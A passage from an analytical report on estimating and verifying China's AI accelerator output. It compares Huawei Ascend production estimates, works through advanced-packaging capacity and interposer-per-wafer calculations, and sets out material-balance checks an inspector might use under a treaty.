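| Baidu Kunlun, first generation | 2.5D with HBM | Laboratory teardown |
| Baidu Kunlun II | One die on an ordinary board, with memory outside the package | Laboratory teardown |
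| Baidu P800 | 2.5D from two sources | Laboratory teardown |
| Cambricon and Alibaba | Probably 2.5D with HBM | Expected demand for HBM |
| Hygon | Not established | – |
| Moore Threads data-centre products | Not established | – |

Knowing who made the processor die does not fill these gaps, because dies from the same SMIC process could go into either kind of package. TrendForce lists Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Moore Threads among the designers that rely on that process.

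### How much output a 2.5D count would cover

Chinese designers shipped about 1.65 million accelerator cards in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that the newsletter writer leonliao reports. If Huawei shipped the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI estimates it made, and all were 910Bs and 910Cs, those two models made up 48 percent of the total. Baidu had about 7 percent, and if all its cards were P800s, the products with known 2.5D packages made up about 55 percent. Adding Cambricon, with 7 percent, would raise this to about 62 percent. The true share of cards with 2.5D packages could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, depending mainly on Alibaba and the smaller designers.

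Huawei's share of computing power depends on how powerful the other designers' cards were. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 of the 2025 Ascends to be 910Cs, each with the processing power of about two 910Bs. Huawei supplied 63 percent of the computing power if the average card from another designer matched a 910B, and 46 percent if it matched a 910C.

Coverage probably fell in 2026 because of the 950PR. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that a 950 has roughly half the computing power of an H100 and that Huawei's total is 880,000 H100 equivalents. The 910C figure is that total minus the 950's share.

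| Ascend output, 2026 | Units | H100 equivalents | Combined memory bandwidth, million terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, probably without HBM | 750,000 | 375,000 | 1.20 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 345,000 | 1.38 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 160,000 | 1.28 |
| Share with HBM | 50% | 57% | 69% |

The content-based definition suggested earlier, a package that joins a processor to HBM, would therefore miss half of Huawei's accelerators and more than two-fifths of their computing power. Epoch AI assumes that there will be enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 of the 950DTs. If none of those were made, the definition would cover only 40 percent of units and 51 percent of computing power.

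Defining the item by its interposer might bring the 950PR back in. The chip has at least two compute dies that must exchange data. An interposer or silicon bridge could connect them, as could an ordinary substrate at lower density, and the photograph does not show which the chip uses. A safer treaty definition would cover any package that joins a large processor die either to HBM or to another large processor die. This would also cover some server processors, but inspectors could separate those by product.

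The range is much wider for all Chinese designers together. If Huawei again made about half of the accelerators in 2026, a count based on HBM would cover 25 percent of all units with no other designer using HBM, and 75 percent with all of them using it. Under the same assumptions, it would cover 29 to 79 percent of computing power if the other designers' accelerators were on average as powerful as Huawei's. The upper half of each range looks more likely because several of the larger designers seem to want HBM, but no one has published the teardowns that would confirm it.

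### Moving to ordinary substrates

A limit on 2.5D packages would give designers a reason to use something else, and Baidu has shown that they can. It dropped 2.5D packaging for its second Kunlun processor, which had twice the computing power of the first and used less electricity, though it also had a newer design.

Memory bandwidth is the main loss. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same compute dies, but the 950PR has 60 percent less bandwidth than the 950DT. Lower bandwidth has little effect when a language model processes a prompt, because the chip does many calculations for each byte it fetches from memory. It slows the model more when generating an answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each new token (a word or piece of a word).

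Suppose a model has 80 gigabytes of parameters and serves one user. Reading all the parameters takes 20 milliseconds at 4 terabytes a second and 50 milliseconds at 1.6, so the maximum output drops from 50 tokens a second to 20. When a chip serves many users at once, they share each reading, but the chip with slower memory still reaches its limit earlier.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues considered LPDDR and similar memory unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at large scale. Huawei has since begun mass-producing the 950PR for reading prompts, which weakens their argument for that task. A data centre could use 950PRs to read prompts and a smaller number of HBM accelerators to write answers. A count based on 2.5D packaging might then include only the HBM accelerators.

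A single large die would avoid connections between processor dies, but it would lose more of each wafer to defects. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 20 percent of dies with twice that area, so the same wafers would yield less than half as much working silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for China to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

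Huawei's plans also depend on more packaging. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) gives late 2028 as the release date for the Ascend 970. Epoch AI expects most of the planned fourfold performance gain from the 950 to the 970 to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026) reports that Huawei is also due to present an HBM design with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current standard. An ordinary substrate would be poorly suited to that many connections.

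The dense connections do not require a full interposer. TrendForce reported on a Huawei patent that seems to describe a multi-die processor connected by silicon bridges. A definition based on interposers could exclude such a processor, as it could exclude products that use Intel's bridges.

### Moving to direct 3D stacking

Direct stacking might not reduce performance, since it shortens the connections between dies. Its drawbacks are heat, difficult manufacturing and the loss of the whole stack if one layer fails.

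Huawei already sells a stacked phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. It uses LogicFolding, Huawei's method of splitting a processor's circuits between dies bonded face to face. A teardown showed that the lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). This is a more modest use of stacking than dividing the main processing circuits between two layers. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030.

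Such an accelerator would still count as 2.5D if its processor dies were stacked but HBM sat beside the stack. Placing the memory on the processor could take it out of the count, because the two would no longer need an interposer between them. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a Chinese company, DFSX, that is working on stacked memory and a mix of 2.5D and 3D packaging to get around the HBM shortage.

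Such a shift would change where inspectors had to count capacity. Some hybrid bonding joins whole wafers before they are cut into dies, and a foundry or memory maker could do this in its own factory. A declaration that covered only interposer lines would omit this work, so it should also include lines that bond processors directly to memory.

### Few samples and late results

A teardown gives no production volume. The 910C samples would have looked the same whether Huawei had made ten thousand or a million.

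Small samples can also miss a second source. If a laboratory opens ten randomly chosen accelerators and finds TSMC dies in all of them, as many as 26 percent of the whole production run could still have dies from elsewhere, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With three samples, the figure is 63 percent. Ruling out a second source with a 1 percent share would take about 300 samples, and the laboratory would have to destroy them all. Real purchases are also not random samples, because several accelerators from one server may come from the same batch.

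Results also arrive late. Ahmad and Wagner published their findings about seven months after CXMT packaged the phone memory. TechInsights' results for the 910C reached the press about a year after TSMC stopped making the dies. Accelerators are probably harder to buy than phones, since Huawei sells many of them inside large systems to a limited number of customers. Epoch AI estimates that the 950 series makes up about 70 percent of Huawei's accelerator output in 2026, but its packaging is still known mainly from a photograph.

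## What analysts' production models estimate

Analysts use parts lists from teardowns of accelerators to estimate how many accelerators China makes. They estimate how many sets of parts the makers could obtain in a year, then how many of those sets would survive packaging. Most published work concerns Huawei.

### How the models work

An analyst divides the supply of working processor dies by the number in each accelerator, and does the same for memory stacks. The packaging lines set another limit, the number of packages they can start. Production cannot exceed the smallest of these numbers, and some packages will fail:

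finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (processor dies ÷ dies per package, memory stacks ÷ stacks per package, packages the lines can start)

The Ascend 910C has two processor dies and apparently eight memory stacks. Suppose Huawei has 2 million dies and 4 million stacks, and its packagers can start 700,000 packages. The dies are enough for 1 million packages but the stacks for only 500,000, so more dies or packaging machines would not increase output. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei finishes 400,000 accelerators.

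An analyst who is confident that memory limits chip production can leave packaging capacity out of a production model. Epoch AI does this in its estimates through 2028, and notes that they would be upper bounds if packaging or processor dies ran short before memory did.

Packaging yield still matters a great deal, as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's foreign memory supply shows. Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte memory stacks before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone supplied 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the total, or 166 million gigabytes. The accelerators Huawei made from late 2024 to the end of 2025 contain about 97 million gigabytes, but making them at 80 percent yield would have used 122 million. The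 remaining 45 million would be enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs and, at the same yield, finish 280,000.

That last figure is based on an assumed yield of 80 percent, and no Chinese packager appears to publish a yield for these products. At 70 percent, the figure drops to 150,000, because past production would have used up more of the memory and fewer of the new packages would work. At 90 percent, it rises to 410,000.

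### The published estimates

The lowest figure for 2025 came from the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire compares this with a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. Tsai and Li cite a Financial Times report of a plan for 400,000 chips, made up of 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 of the older 910Bs. Mizuho Securities, a Japanese brokerage, predicted 700,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

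IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei plans to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. DIGITIMES's market research report *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) puts that year's shipments by all Chinese vendors at 2.123 million accelerators, more than half of them from Huawei.

| Source and date | Main inputs | Estimate for Huawei |
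|---|---|---|
| **For 2025** | | |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | None given | 200,000 (all Chinese makers) |
| Financial Times, relayed by Tsai and Li, 2025 | Huawei's plan; die yield near 40% | 400,000 |
| Mizuho, relayed by TechNode, May 2025 | Die yield near 30% | 700,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2.9 million TSMC dies, plus SMIC's; 13 million foreign memory stacks | 805,000 |
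| Epoch AI, 2026 | 13 million foreign stacks, 80% of them for Huawei; packaging yield of 80% | 800,000 |
| **For 2026** | | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2 million Chinese stacks and no foreign ones | 250,000–300,000 |
| Bloomberg, relayed by IEEE ComSoc, 2025 | Huawei's plan; up to 1.6 million dies | 600,000 910Cs, plus other models |
| McGuire, December 2025 | Two scenarios, not forecasts | 1 million or 2 million |
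| DIGITIMES, April 2026 | Not public | More than 1.06 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Four sources of memory; packaging yield of 80% | 1.5 million |

The highest estimate for 2025 is four times the lowest. The two highest estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both start from the same figure of 13 million memory stacks.

### A fivefold difference for 2026

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 is about one-fifth of Epoch AI's estimate, almost entirely because Epoch AI includes accelerators that don't use Chinese HBM. These are 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that probably use no HBM, 430,000 910Cs with foreign memory bought or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026. The figures for how many accelerators Huawei could make with Chinese HBM are close. Patel and colleagues expected 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000.

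Patel and colleagues left out all of these. They ruled out memory other than HBM for leading models, expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of 2025, and assumed no smuggling. With the 950PR in mass production, their forecast now looks far too low for total Ascend output, though it may still prove about right for accelerators with Chinese HBM.

Even that agreement is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to have less memory but puts it into a chip that needs half as many stacks. The 910C apparently needs eight stacks and the 950DT needs four, so 2 million stacks would supply 250,000 910Cs or 500,000 950DTs before losses. At 80 percent yield, Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs would use only 1.2 million stacks.

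The disagreement over the foreign stock may come from the accelerators made in 2024. If Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks and lost one package in five, the total output that Patel and colleagues estimate for 2024 and 2025 would have used nearly all of its share. Epoch AI subtracts only production from late 2024 onwards, which leaves enough stacks for the 280,000 910Cs calculated above. The 430,000 also includes 150,000 that Epoch AI attributes to smuggling in 2025.

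The smuggling estimates are the weakest part of the model, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. Epoch AI looks for unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, treats the excess as sales of smuggled HBM, and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the 80,000 950DTs correspond to about $180 million of unexplained revenue. At $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to only 40,000 chips.

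Timing also has a large effect when production is growing quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only in December and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator, so only wafers started by July count toward 2026 output. With steady growth, CXMT would start about 86,000 wafers by then, compared with 360,000 over the year if it made 30,000 every month. According to Epoch AI, these two assumptions reduce Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

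The delay may be longer for processor dies. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to go from wafer start to packaged Ascend, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. A model that counts accelerators in the year SMIC starts the wafers would give quite different annual totals from one that counts them when they are packaged.

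### Dies, accelerators and yields

Some differences between the estimates come from whether analysts count dies or accelerators. At two dies each, Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies would be enough for at most 800,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascend accelerators would contain 3 million processor dies.

The term "yield" causes a similar problem. Mizuho's 30 percent and the Financial Times's 40 percent are the share of dies on a wafer that work, though news reports call them the yield of the 910C. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley also put the die yield for the 910B at 30 percent in 2025, rising to 70 percent by 2027. At Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80 percent, 13 million memory stacks are enough for 1.3 million 910Cs, but they would seem enough for fewer than 500,000 if someone mistook the 30 percent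 die yield for a packaging yield.

Figures can also change when one publication cites another. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators for 2025, but the firm's September 2025 report gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. McGuire may have used an earlier estimate or put the figure under the wrong year.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only accelerators with dies made in China, in which case it would not conflict with a much higher total that included TSMC's dies. Patel and colleagues took it as an estimate of total output and thought it was far too low.

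### The stock of TSMC-made dies

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a lower figure of more than 2 million from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which attributed it to government officials. These are dies, although the article's title calls them chips, and the think tank calculated that they would be enough for 1 million 910Cs.

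The difference affects how many dies SMIC must have supplied. If all of Huawei's 2024 units were 910Bs, Patel and colleagues' production figures for 2024 and 2025 imply nearly 2 million dies in finished accelerators. At 80 percent packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies. A stock of 2.9 million could have covered all of them without SMIC, while a stock of 2 million would have left SMIC to supply about half a million.

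McGuire says TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in the 910B and 910C. The teardowns are consistent with this, since every sample contained TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues, however, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If SMIC did, Huawei entered 2026 with a large surplus of processor dies.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. While the dies lasted, an inspector who studied only Chinese wafer factories would have missed the accelerators containing them. Packaging records would include those accelerators if they were assembled in China. This is one of the stronger arguments for a checkpoint at the packaging stage.

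### Checking the totals against sales

Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on these estimates that does not depend on memory stacks. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026. Morgan Stanley put Huawei's cost at 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for a 910B and 110,000 yuan (about $15,000) for a 910C. If Huawei had sold the chips at cost, the 805,000 units in Patel and colleagues' estimate would have brought in about $11 billion, and the 400,000 in the Financial Times report about $3.6 billion. The reported 2025 revenue of $7.5 billion is between the two.

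Dividing the 2026 revenue by Epoch AI's 1.5 million units gives $8,000 per unit, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI considers a reasonable price for a 950DT. The revenue figures therefore suggest that the higher unit estimates are too high, but do not prove it, because Huawei may keep some accelerators for its own use or sell them in a later year, and the cost figures are second-hand.

Estimates for the whole Chinese industry conflict too. DIGITIMES's forecast of 136 percent growth in 2026 implies that Chinese vendors shipped about 900,000 high-end data-centre accelerators in 2025. IDC's figure for that year was 1.65 million cards. If Huawei made 800,000, its share was 89 percent using DIGITIMES's figure and 48 percent using IDC's. DIGITIMES's category is probably narrower, but its public summary does not list the products counted.

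### Is packaging the limit?

Patel and colleagues argue that memory is the bottleneck. Part of their evidence is that SMIC could make more processor dies than Huawei turned into accelerators. This is good evidence that something after wafer fabrication limited production, but a packaging shortage would leave dies unused just as a memory shortage would.

Other evidence points more directly to a memory shortage. During trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Epoch AI reads the 950PR's slower memory as a way to save scarce HBM for the 950DT. Huawei would have had less reason to do this if only packaging had been scarce.

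Packaging should also be easier to expand than wafer production. Epoch AI finds that most of the tools for hybrid bonding, the most demanding kind of packaging, are outside the export controls.

TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026), by contrast, lists CoWoS packaging beside HBM and advanced processor manufacturing as "severely constrained". That description may refer to Chinese designers' access to TSMC rather than to the capacity of Chinese lines. DIGITIMES names low wafer yields and unstable HBM supply among the constraints on Chinese vendors, but not packaging.

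The packagers' own statements do not show whether they are short of machines now. Yicai reported that JCET is building its new Shanghai plant to meet growing customer demand, but a company can expect demand in 2028 without having a shortage today. The same is true of the companies behind the many projects that TrendForce counted in 2026. SJ Semiconductor has reported tight supplies of core materials for multi-chip packaging. If those materials include HBM, its report supports Patel and colleagues' view. If they are interposers or substrates, packaging is short of inputs, but the machines may still have spare capacity.

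SJ Semiconductor's sales fit the memory explanation fairly well. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators with HBM in 2025, if all of that year's Ascends used it, and will make about 750,000 in 2026. All of the growth in its total accelerator output comes from the 950PR, which may not need 2.5D packaging. SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip revenue was almost unchanged in the first half of 2026, as one would expect if it packages most of the HBM models. But the company has not named Huawei as its main customer, and a change in prices could also explain the flat revenue.

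It is hard to tell whether the lines are busy. Assuming roughly 20 packages per wafer and an 80 percent yield, 750,000 accelerators would need about 3,900 wafers a month, or about 7,800 if the 950PR also uses 2.5D packaging. SJ Semiconductor's revenue implies that it processed between 3,600 and 14,400 wafers a month in early 2026, depending on the price. That range runs from barely enough for Huawei's HBM models alone to enough for every Ascend, with thousands of wafers a month left for other customers.

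The limit could also differ between products. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR does not use HBM, HBM supply cannot limit its production. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's target of 750,000 chips would still fall short of demand, and emphasizes SMIC's capacity. At 80 percent packaging yield, the target requires almost 1.9 million processor dies. A wafer fits roughly 140 dies of this size, so even if only 30 percent of them worked, SMIC would need about 3,700 wafers a month.

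Whether SMIC can spare that many wafers depends on its total capacity, which is also disputed. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for processes of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware describes a fivefold expansion to 100,000, which implies a starting point of 20,000. The 950PR would take 8 percent of capacity at 45,000 wafers a month, or 19 percent at 20,000. Either share seems possible, though phone processors and other companies' accelerators need the same production lines.

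Memory was probably the main limit on production of accelerators with HBM in 2025 and 2026. It is much less clear that memory was the main limit for the 950PR, and public evidence does not rule out a packaging shortage for that chip. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in August that the 910C had sold out in China, so customers evidently wanted more than Huawei could deliver.

### National capacity in wafers per month

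No independent estimate of China's total 2.5D capacity in wafers per month appears to be public. A brokerage note from June 2025 gives 16,000 wafers a month for SJ Semiconductor, but the number comes from a local development zone's description of a project that was not yet complete.

The closest thing to an outside estimate is DIGITIMES's 2025 forecast that global capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging would reach 1.313 million wafers in 2026, with 28 percent of it "CoWoS-like". The other 72 percent averages about 79,000 wafers a month, which matches the separate forecast of TSMC's capacity in the same research. The CoWoS-like share, about 30,600 wafers a month, must therefore belong to companies other than TSMC.

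China's part has to be smaller, because the category includes Amkor, an American packager, and possibly others. DIGITIMES names SJ Semiconductor as the key Chinese company for this kind of packaging. But the forecast may leave out captive lines that analysts do not know about. Even if the whole 30,600 were Chinese, it would be a poor ceiling for a declaration, because that capacity could package almost 6 million accelerators a year at the same yield and number of packages per wafer.

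### Why idle capacity weakens a check

When memory limits production, packaging capacity gives only a loose upper bound on the number of accelerators. If China's lines could process 10,000 wafers a month, again with 20 packages per wafer and an 80 percent yield, they could finish 1.92 million accelerators a year. If the country had only enough HBM for 750,000, more than half of that capacity would be idle. An inspector who knew only the capacity could reject a declaration of 2 million but would have to accept 750,000 or 1.5 million as possible. The memory supply would give a much tighter upper bound of 750,000.

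Idle lines would also let a state use new supplies of memory quickly. A million smuggled stacks would be enough to finish 100,000 910Cs. Packaging them would take 6,250 wafers, which the whole country's lines in this example could process in less than three weeks. This would require no new plants or machines, so inspectors watching for construction would see nothing unusual. Inspectors with access to production records would see the lines' throughput rise.

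Packaging capacity would become a better guide to actual output if memory stopped being scarce. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT's HBM production more than triples between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, to 100,000 wafers a month. If packaging capacity grew more slowly, packaging could become the limiting stage, and the lines would then run close to full capacity.

The research firm Bernstein expects China's capacity to produce AI chips to exceed its total demand by 2028, Forkast reported. If that happens, production would depend on orders, and analysts could not estimate it closely from memory or packaging capacity. Bernstein's forecast is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's, in which Chinese HBM still limits Huawei that year to about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing output.

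## Calculating an accelerator count from packaging records

Analysts have to infer accelerator output from revenue, memory supplies and forecasts because packagers do not publish their production records. An inspector who had those records could calculate it with one multiplication:

accelerators = wafers processed × interposers per wafer × packaging yield

With installed capacity in place of wafers processed, the result is a ceiling, the most accelerators that the line could have finished.

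Epoch AI runs the same calculation in reverse for American chip designers. It divides each designer's accelerator count by the packages per wafer and the yield to estimate how many CoWoS wafers the designer used. Epoch AI has to estimate the packages per wafer and the yield because the designers and TSMC don't disclose them, but a packaging plant would have both on file.

### How many interposers fit on a wafer

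An interposer has to be large enough to carry every die in the package. To estimate its size, Epoch AI lays out the dies and allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each memory stack. Nvidia's H100 has a processor die of 814 square millimetres and six memory positions. Together, these take up 1,540 square millimetres. Two exposure fields of 26 by 33 millimetres cover 1,716 square millimetres, which leaves about a tenth of the area for gaps. Casas reported that TSMC's first two-field interposer measured about 1,700 square millimetres and had room for six memory stacks, which matches this estimate.

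The dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C have a total area of about 2,300 square millimetres. If they all share one interposer, it needs nearly three fields (three full fields cover 2,574 square millimetres). The newer 950DT has smaller processor dies and half as many memory stacks, which together take up 1,284 square millimetres. The area of its input and output dies is unknown, but two fields would probably be enough.

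A standard approximation gives the number that fit on a round wafer:

interposers per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and A is the area of one interposer. The first term divides the wafer's area by the interposer's area. The second subtracts the interposers that would hang over the edge. For two fields the result is 41.2 − 16.1, or about 25 interposers per wafer. For three fields it is 27.5 − 13.1, or about 14. Omitting the second term would overestimate output by more than 60 percent for two fields and more than 90 percent for three.

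The approximation is slightly low for pieces this large. A wafer with an unusable 3-millimetre rim fits 28 two-field interposers in a regular grid of 52-by-33-millimetre rectangles, or 17 three-field interposers in a grid of 78-by-33-millimetre rectangles. Other shapes with the same area give slightly different counts. Earlier examples assumed 20 packages per wafer, which is between these two counts.

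Nvidia's production offers a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that the company used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. It sold 4.5 million accelerators that year, or 12 per wafer, but some wafers went into accelerators it did not sell. It had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year, and it had written off another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a model for the Chinese market, after the US restricted their export. Including these raises the figure to between 15 and 16 per wafer. That is plausible for a mix of older products and the larger Blackwell generation, which joins two full-size processor dies to eight memory stacks.

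Epoch AI calculated the 377,000 wafers from its own estimate of packages per wafer, so the check is weaker than it looks and mainly confirms that two geometric calculations agree. Epoch AI's method has some outside support, since the bank JP Morgan put Nvidia's use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's figure of 187,000.

### A line with 16,000 wafers a month

Suppose a line can process 16,000 wafers a month, or 192,000 a year, the capacity SJ Semiconductor's prospectus gives for its multi-chip expansion. At 25 interposers per wafer and a yield of 70 percent, the line could finish 3.36 million accelerators a year. At 14 interposers per wafer and the same yield, it could finish 1.88 million.

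The table adds the counts from the drawn grids and a case with six fields, the size of SJ Semiconductor's newest silicon-bridge process.

| Interposer | Per wafer, by formula | Per wafer, by grid | Millions a year, formula and 70% yield | Millions a year, grid and 70% yield | Millions a year, grid and 95% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fields | 25 | 28 | 3.36 | 3.76 | 5.11 |
| Three fields | 14 | 17 | 1.88 | 2.28 | 3.10 |
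| Six fields | 4 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All of these figures depend on the line running at full capacity all year and making only one model of accelerator, and neither is likely. SJ Semiconductor's planned wafers include packages for phone processors, and if those took half of the line's capacity, every figure would halve. Even TSMC's lines did not stay full of AI work for long. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used 98 or 99 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity around the end of 2024, then 83 to 86 percent for the rest of 2025, as TSMC added machines. Other customers may have used some of the remainder.

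The 70 percent yield is also an assumption. Patel and colleagues assume that Chinese packaging yields are lower than those of TSMC, ASE or Amkor. Epoch AI uses a yield of 95 to 99 percent for silicon-interposer packages at TSMC.

A ceiling on output should assume a high yield and the higher count per wafer, because it has to hold even if the plant performs better than its owner admits. Lower values are reasonable for a cautious estimate of output. But an inspector who used 1.88 million as the limit for a three-field product could accuse an honest plant of cheating, because with a good yield it could finish 3 million.

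### Why the ceiling tests a declaration poorly

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 accelerators with HBM in 2026. The ceilings of 1.88 million and 3.36 million are 2.5 and 4.5 times that estimate. A declaration of half the estimate (375,000) or twice the estimate (1.5 million) would also be below both ceilings.

At 70 percent yield, 750,000 accelerators would need about 3,600 wafers a month with two-field interposers or 6,400 with three-field ones. This would use between 22 and 40 percent of the line's capacity.

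Using the number of wafers processed removes the largest source of error, which is uncertainty about how much of the line stood idle. An inspector would still need to know what was on each wafer and how many packages worked. The plant's owner could misstate both, so the inspector would also need a second way to calculate the total.

### The material balance

Every accelerator uses up a fixed set of parts, and those parts have to come from somewhere. A material balance is an account of them over a period:

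opening stock + receipts = parts in good packages + scrap + parts sent elsewhere + closing stock

Nuclear inspectors work with accounts of this kind. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and how inspectors regularly check these accounts through on-site measurement and surveillance. Accelerator parts are in some respects easier to count than uranium because they come in whole units.

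Take a plant that packages an accelerator with two processor dies, eight memory stacks, one interposer and one substrate. In one quarter it starts and completes 100,000 packages. Of these, 12,000 fail before the plant mounts them on a substrate, another 8,000 fail final test, and 80,000 pass. It sends no loose parts elsewhere. The account, in thousands, might look like this:

| Part | Opening stock | Received | In good packages | Scrapped | Closing stock |
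|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 30 | 210 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Memory stacks | 100 | 780 | 640 | 160 | 80 |
| Interposers | 5 | 105 | 80 | 22 | 8 |
| Substrates | 10 | 90 | 80 | 8 | 12 |

Each row balances, and the "good packages" column has to agree across the rows. The 160,000 dies, 640,000 stacks, 80,000 interposers and 80,000 substrates all correspond to 80,000 accelerators. The scrap column differs between rows because parts join the package at different stages. The plant scrapped 2,000 defective interposers before attaching any dies to them. It lost only 8,000 substrates because most of the bad packages failed before the plant attached a substrate.

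The substrate row therefore gives the closest estimate of output. The plant used 88,000 substrates to make 80,000 accelerators, so an inspector who knew only the substrate count would overestimate output by at most 10 percent. An inspector working only from the processor dies or memory stacks would overestimate it by 25 percent.

To hide 10,000 accelerators, the owner would have to account for 20,000 missing processor dies, 80,000 memory stacks, 10,000 interposers and 10,000 substrates. That account would have to match the suppliers' delivery records, including those of any outside interposer maker, such as the Taiwanese foundry UMC, which Patel and colleagues identify as one. However, a government that wanted to cheat could tell several domestic suppliers at once to falsify their records.

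Memory stacks are more useful for this purpose than processor dies. They are scarce and expensive, so a surplus of them is harder to obtain and harder to explain. Processor dies could be plentiful. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them.

Processor dies also arrive as whole wafers, and the packager may be the company that tests them. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of the 910C's size. If a plant receives 10,000 wafers and reports that 30 percent of the dies work, it should have 240,000 working dies. If 40 percent actually work, it has 320,000, and the extra 80,000 are enough to start another 40,000 accelerators at two dies each. To detect the difference, an inspector would need the die-by-die wafer test results or a count of the dies after sawing.

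The one serious gap in a material balance is that it cannot detect parts that enter the plant unrecorded and leave it as unrecorded accelerators. Both sides of the account are then too low by the same amount, so they still balance. Inspectors could detect this only by checking suppliers' records or observing the packaging line. Nuclear inspectors had a related problem. According to Baker, their system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

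### How a false yield hides accelerators

An owner can hide output without secret deliveries by declaring a yield lower than the real one. Suppose a plant declares 1 million good packages in a year and a yield of 70 percent. It must then have started about 1.43 million packages. If the parts suppliers confirm this number, the declaration looks sound. But if the real yield was 80 percent, the plant finished about 1.143 million accelerators, and about 143,000 are missing from the declaration.

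The hidden output equals the declared output multiplied by (true yield ÷ declared yield − 1). For the same plant, it grows quickly:

| True yield | Good packages | Unreported |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 75% | 1,071,000 | 71,000 |
| 80% | 1,143,000 | 143,000 |
| 90% | 1,286,000 | 286,000 |
| 95% | 1,357,000 | 357,000 |

An inspector could not dismiss a declared yield of 70 percent as implausible, because new packaging processes often start with low yields and an outsider has no Chinese figure to compare it with. Yields also change for ordinary reasons. TSMC's silicon-bridge version of CoWoS had lower yields when Nvidia began using it for Blackwell, and Epoch AI reports that a change to the masks, the patterns used in lithography, solved the problem by late 2024. A yield that a plant declared honestly in January could be too low by June.

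### Counting the scrap

The false declaration in this example also overstates the number of rejects. At the declared yield of 70 percent, the plant should have about 429,000 failed packages, but it has only 286,000 because its actual yield is 80 percent. An inspector who asked to see the scrap would find a third of it missing.

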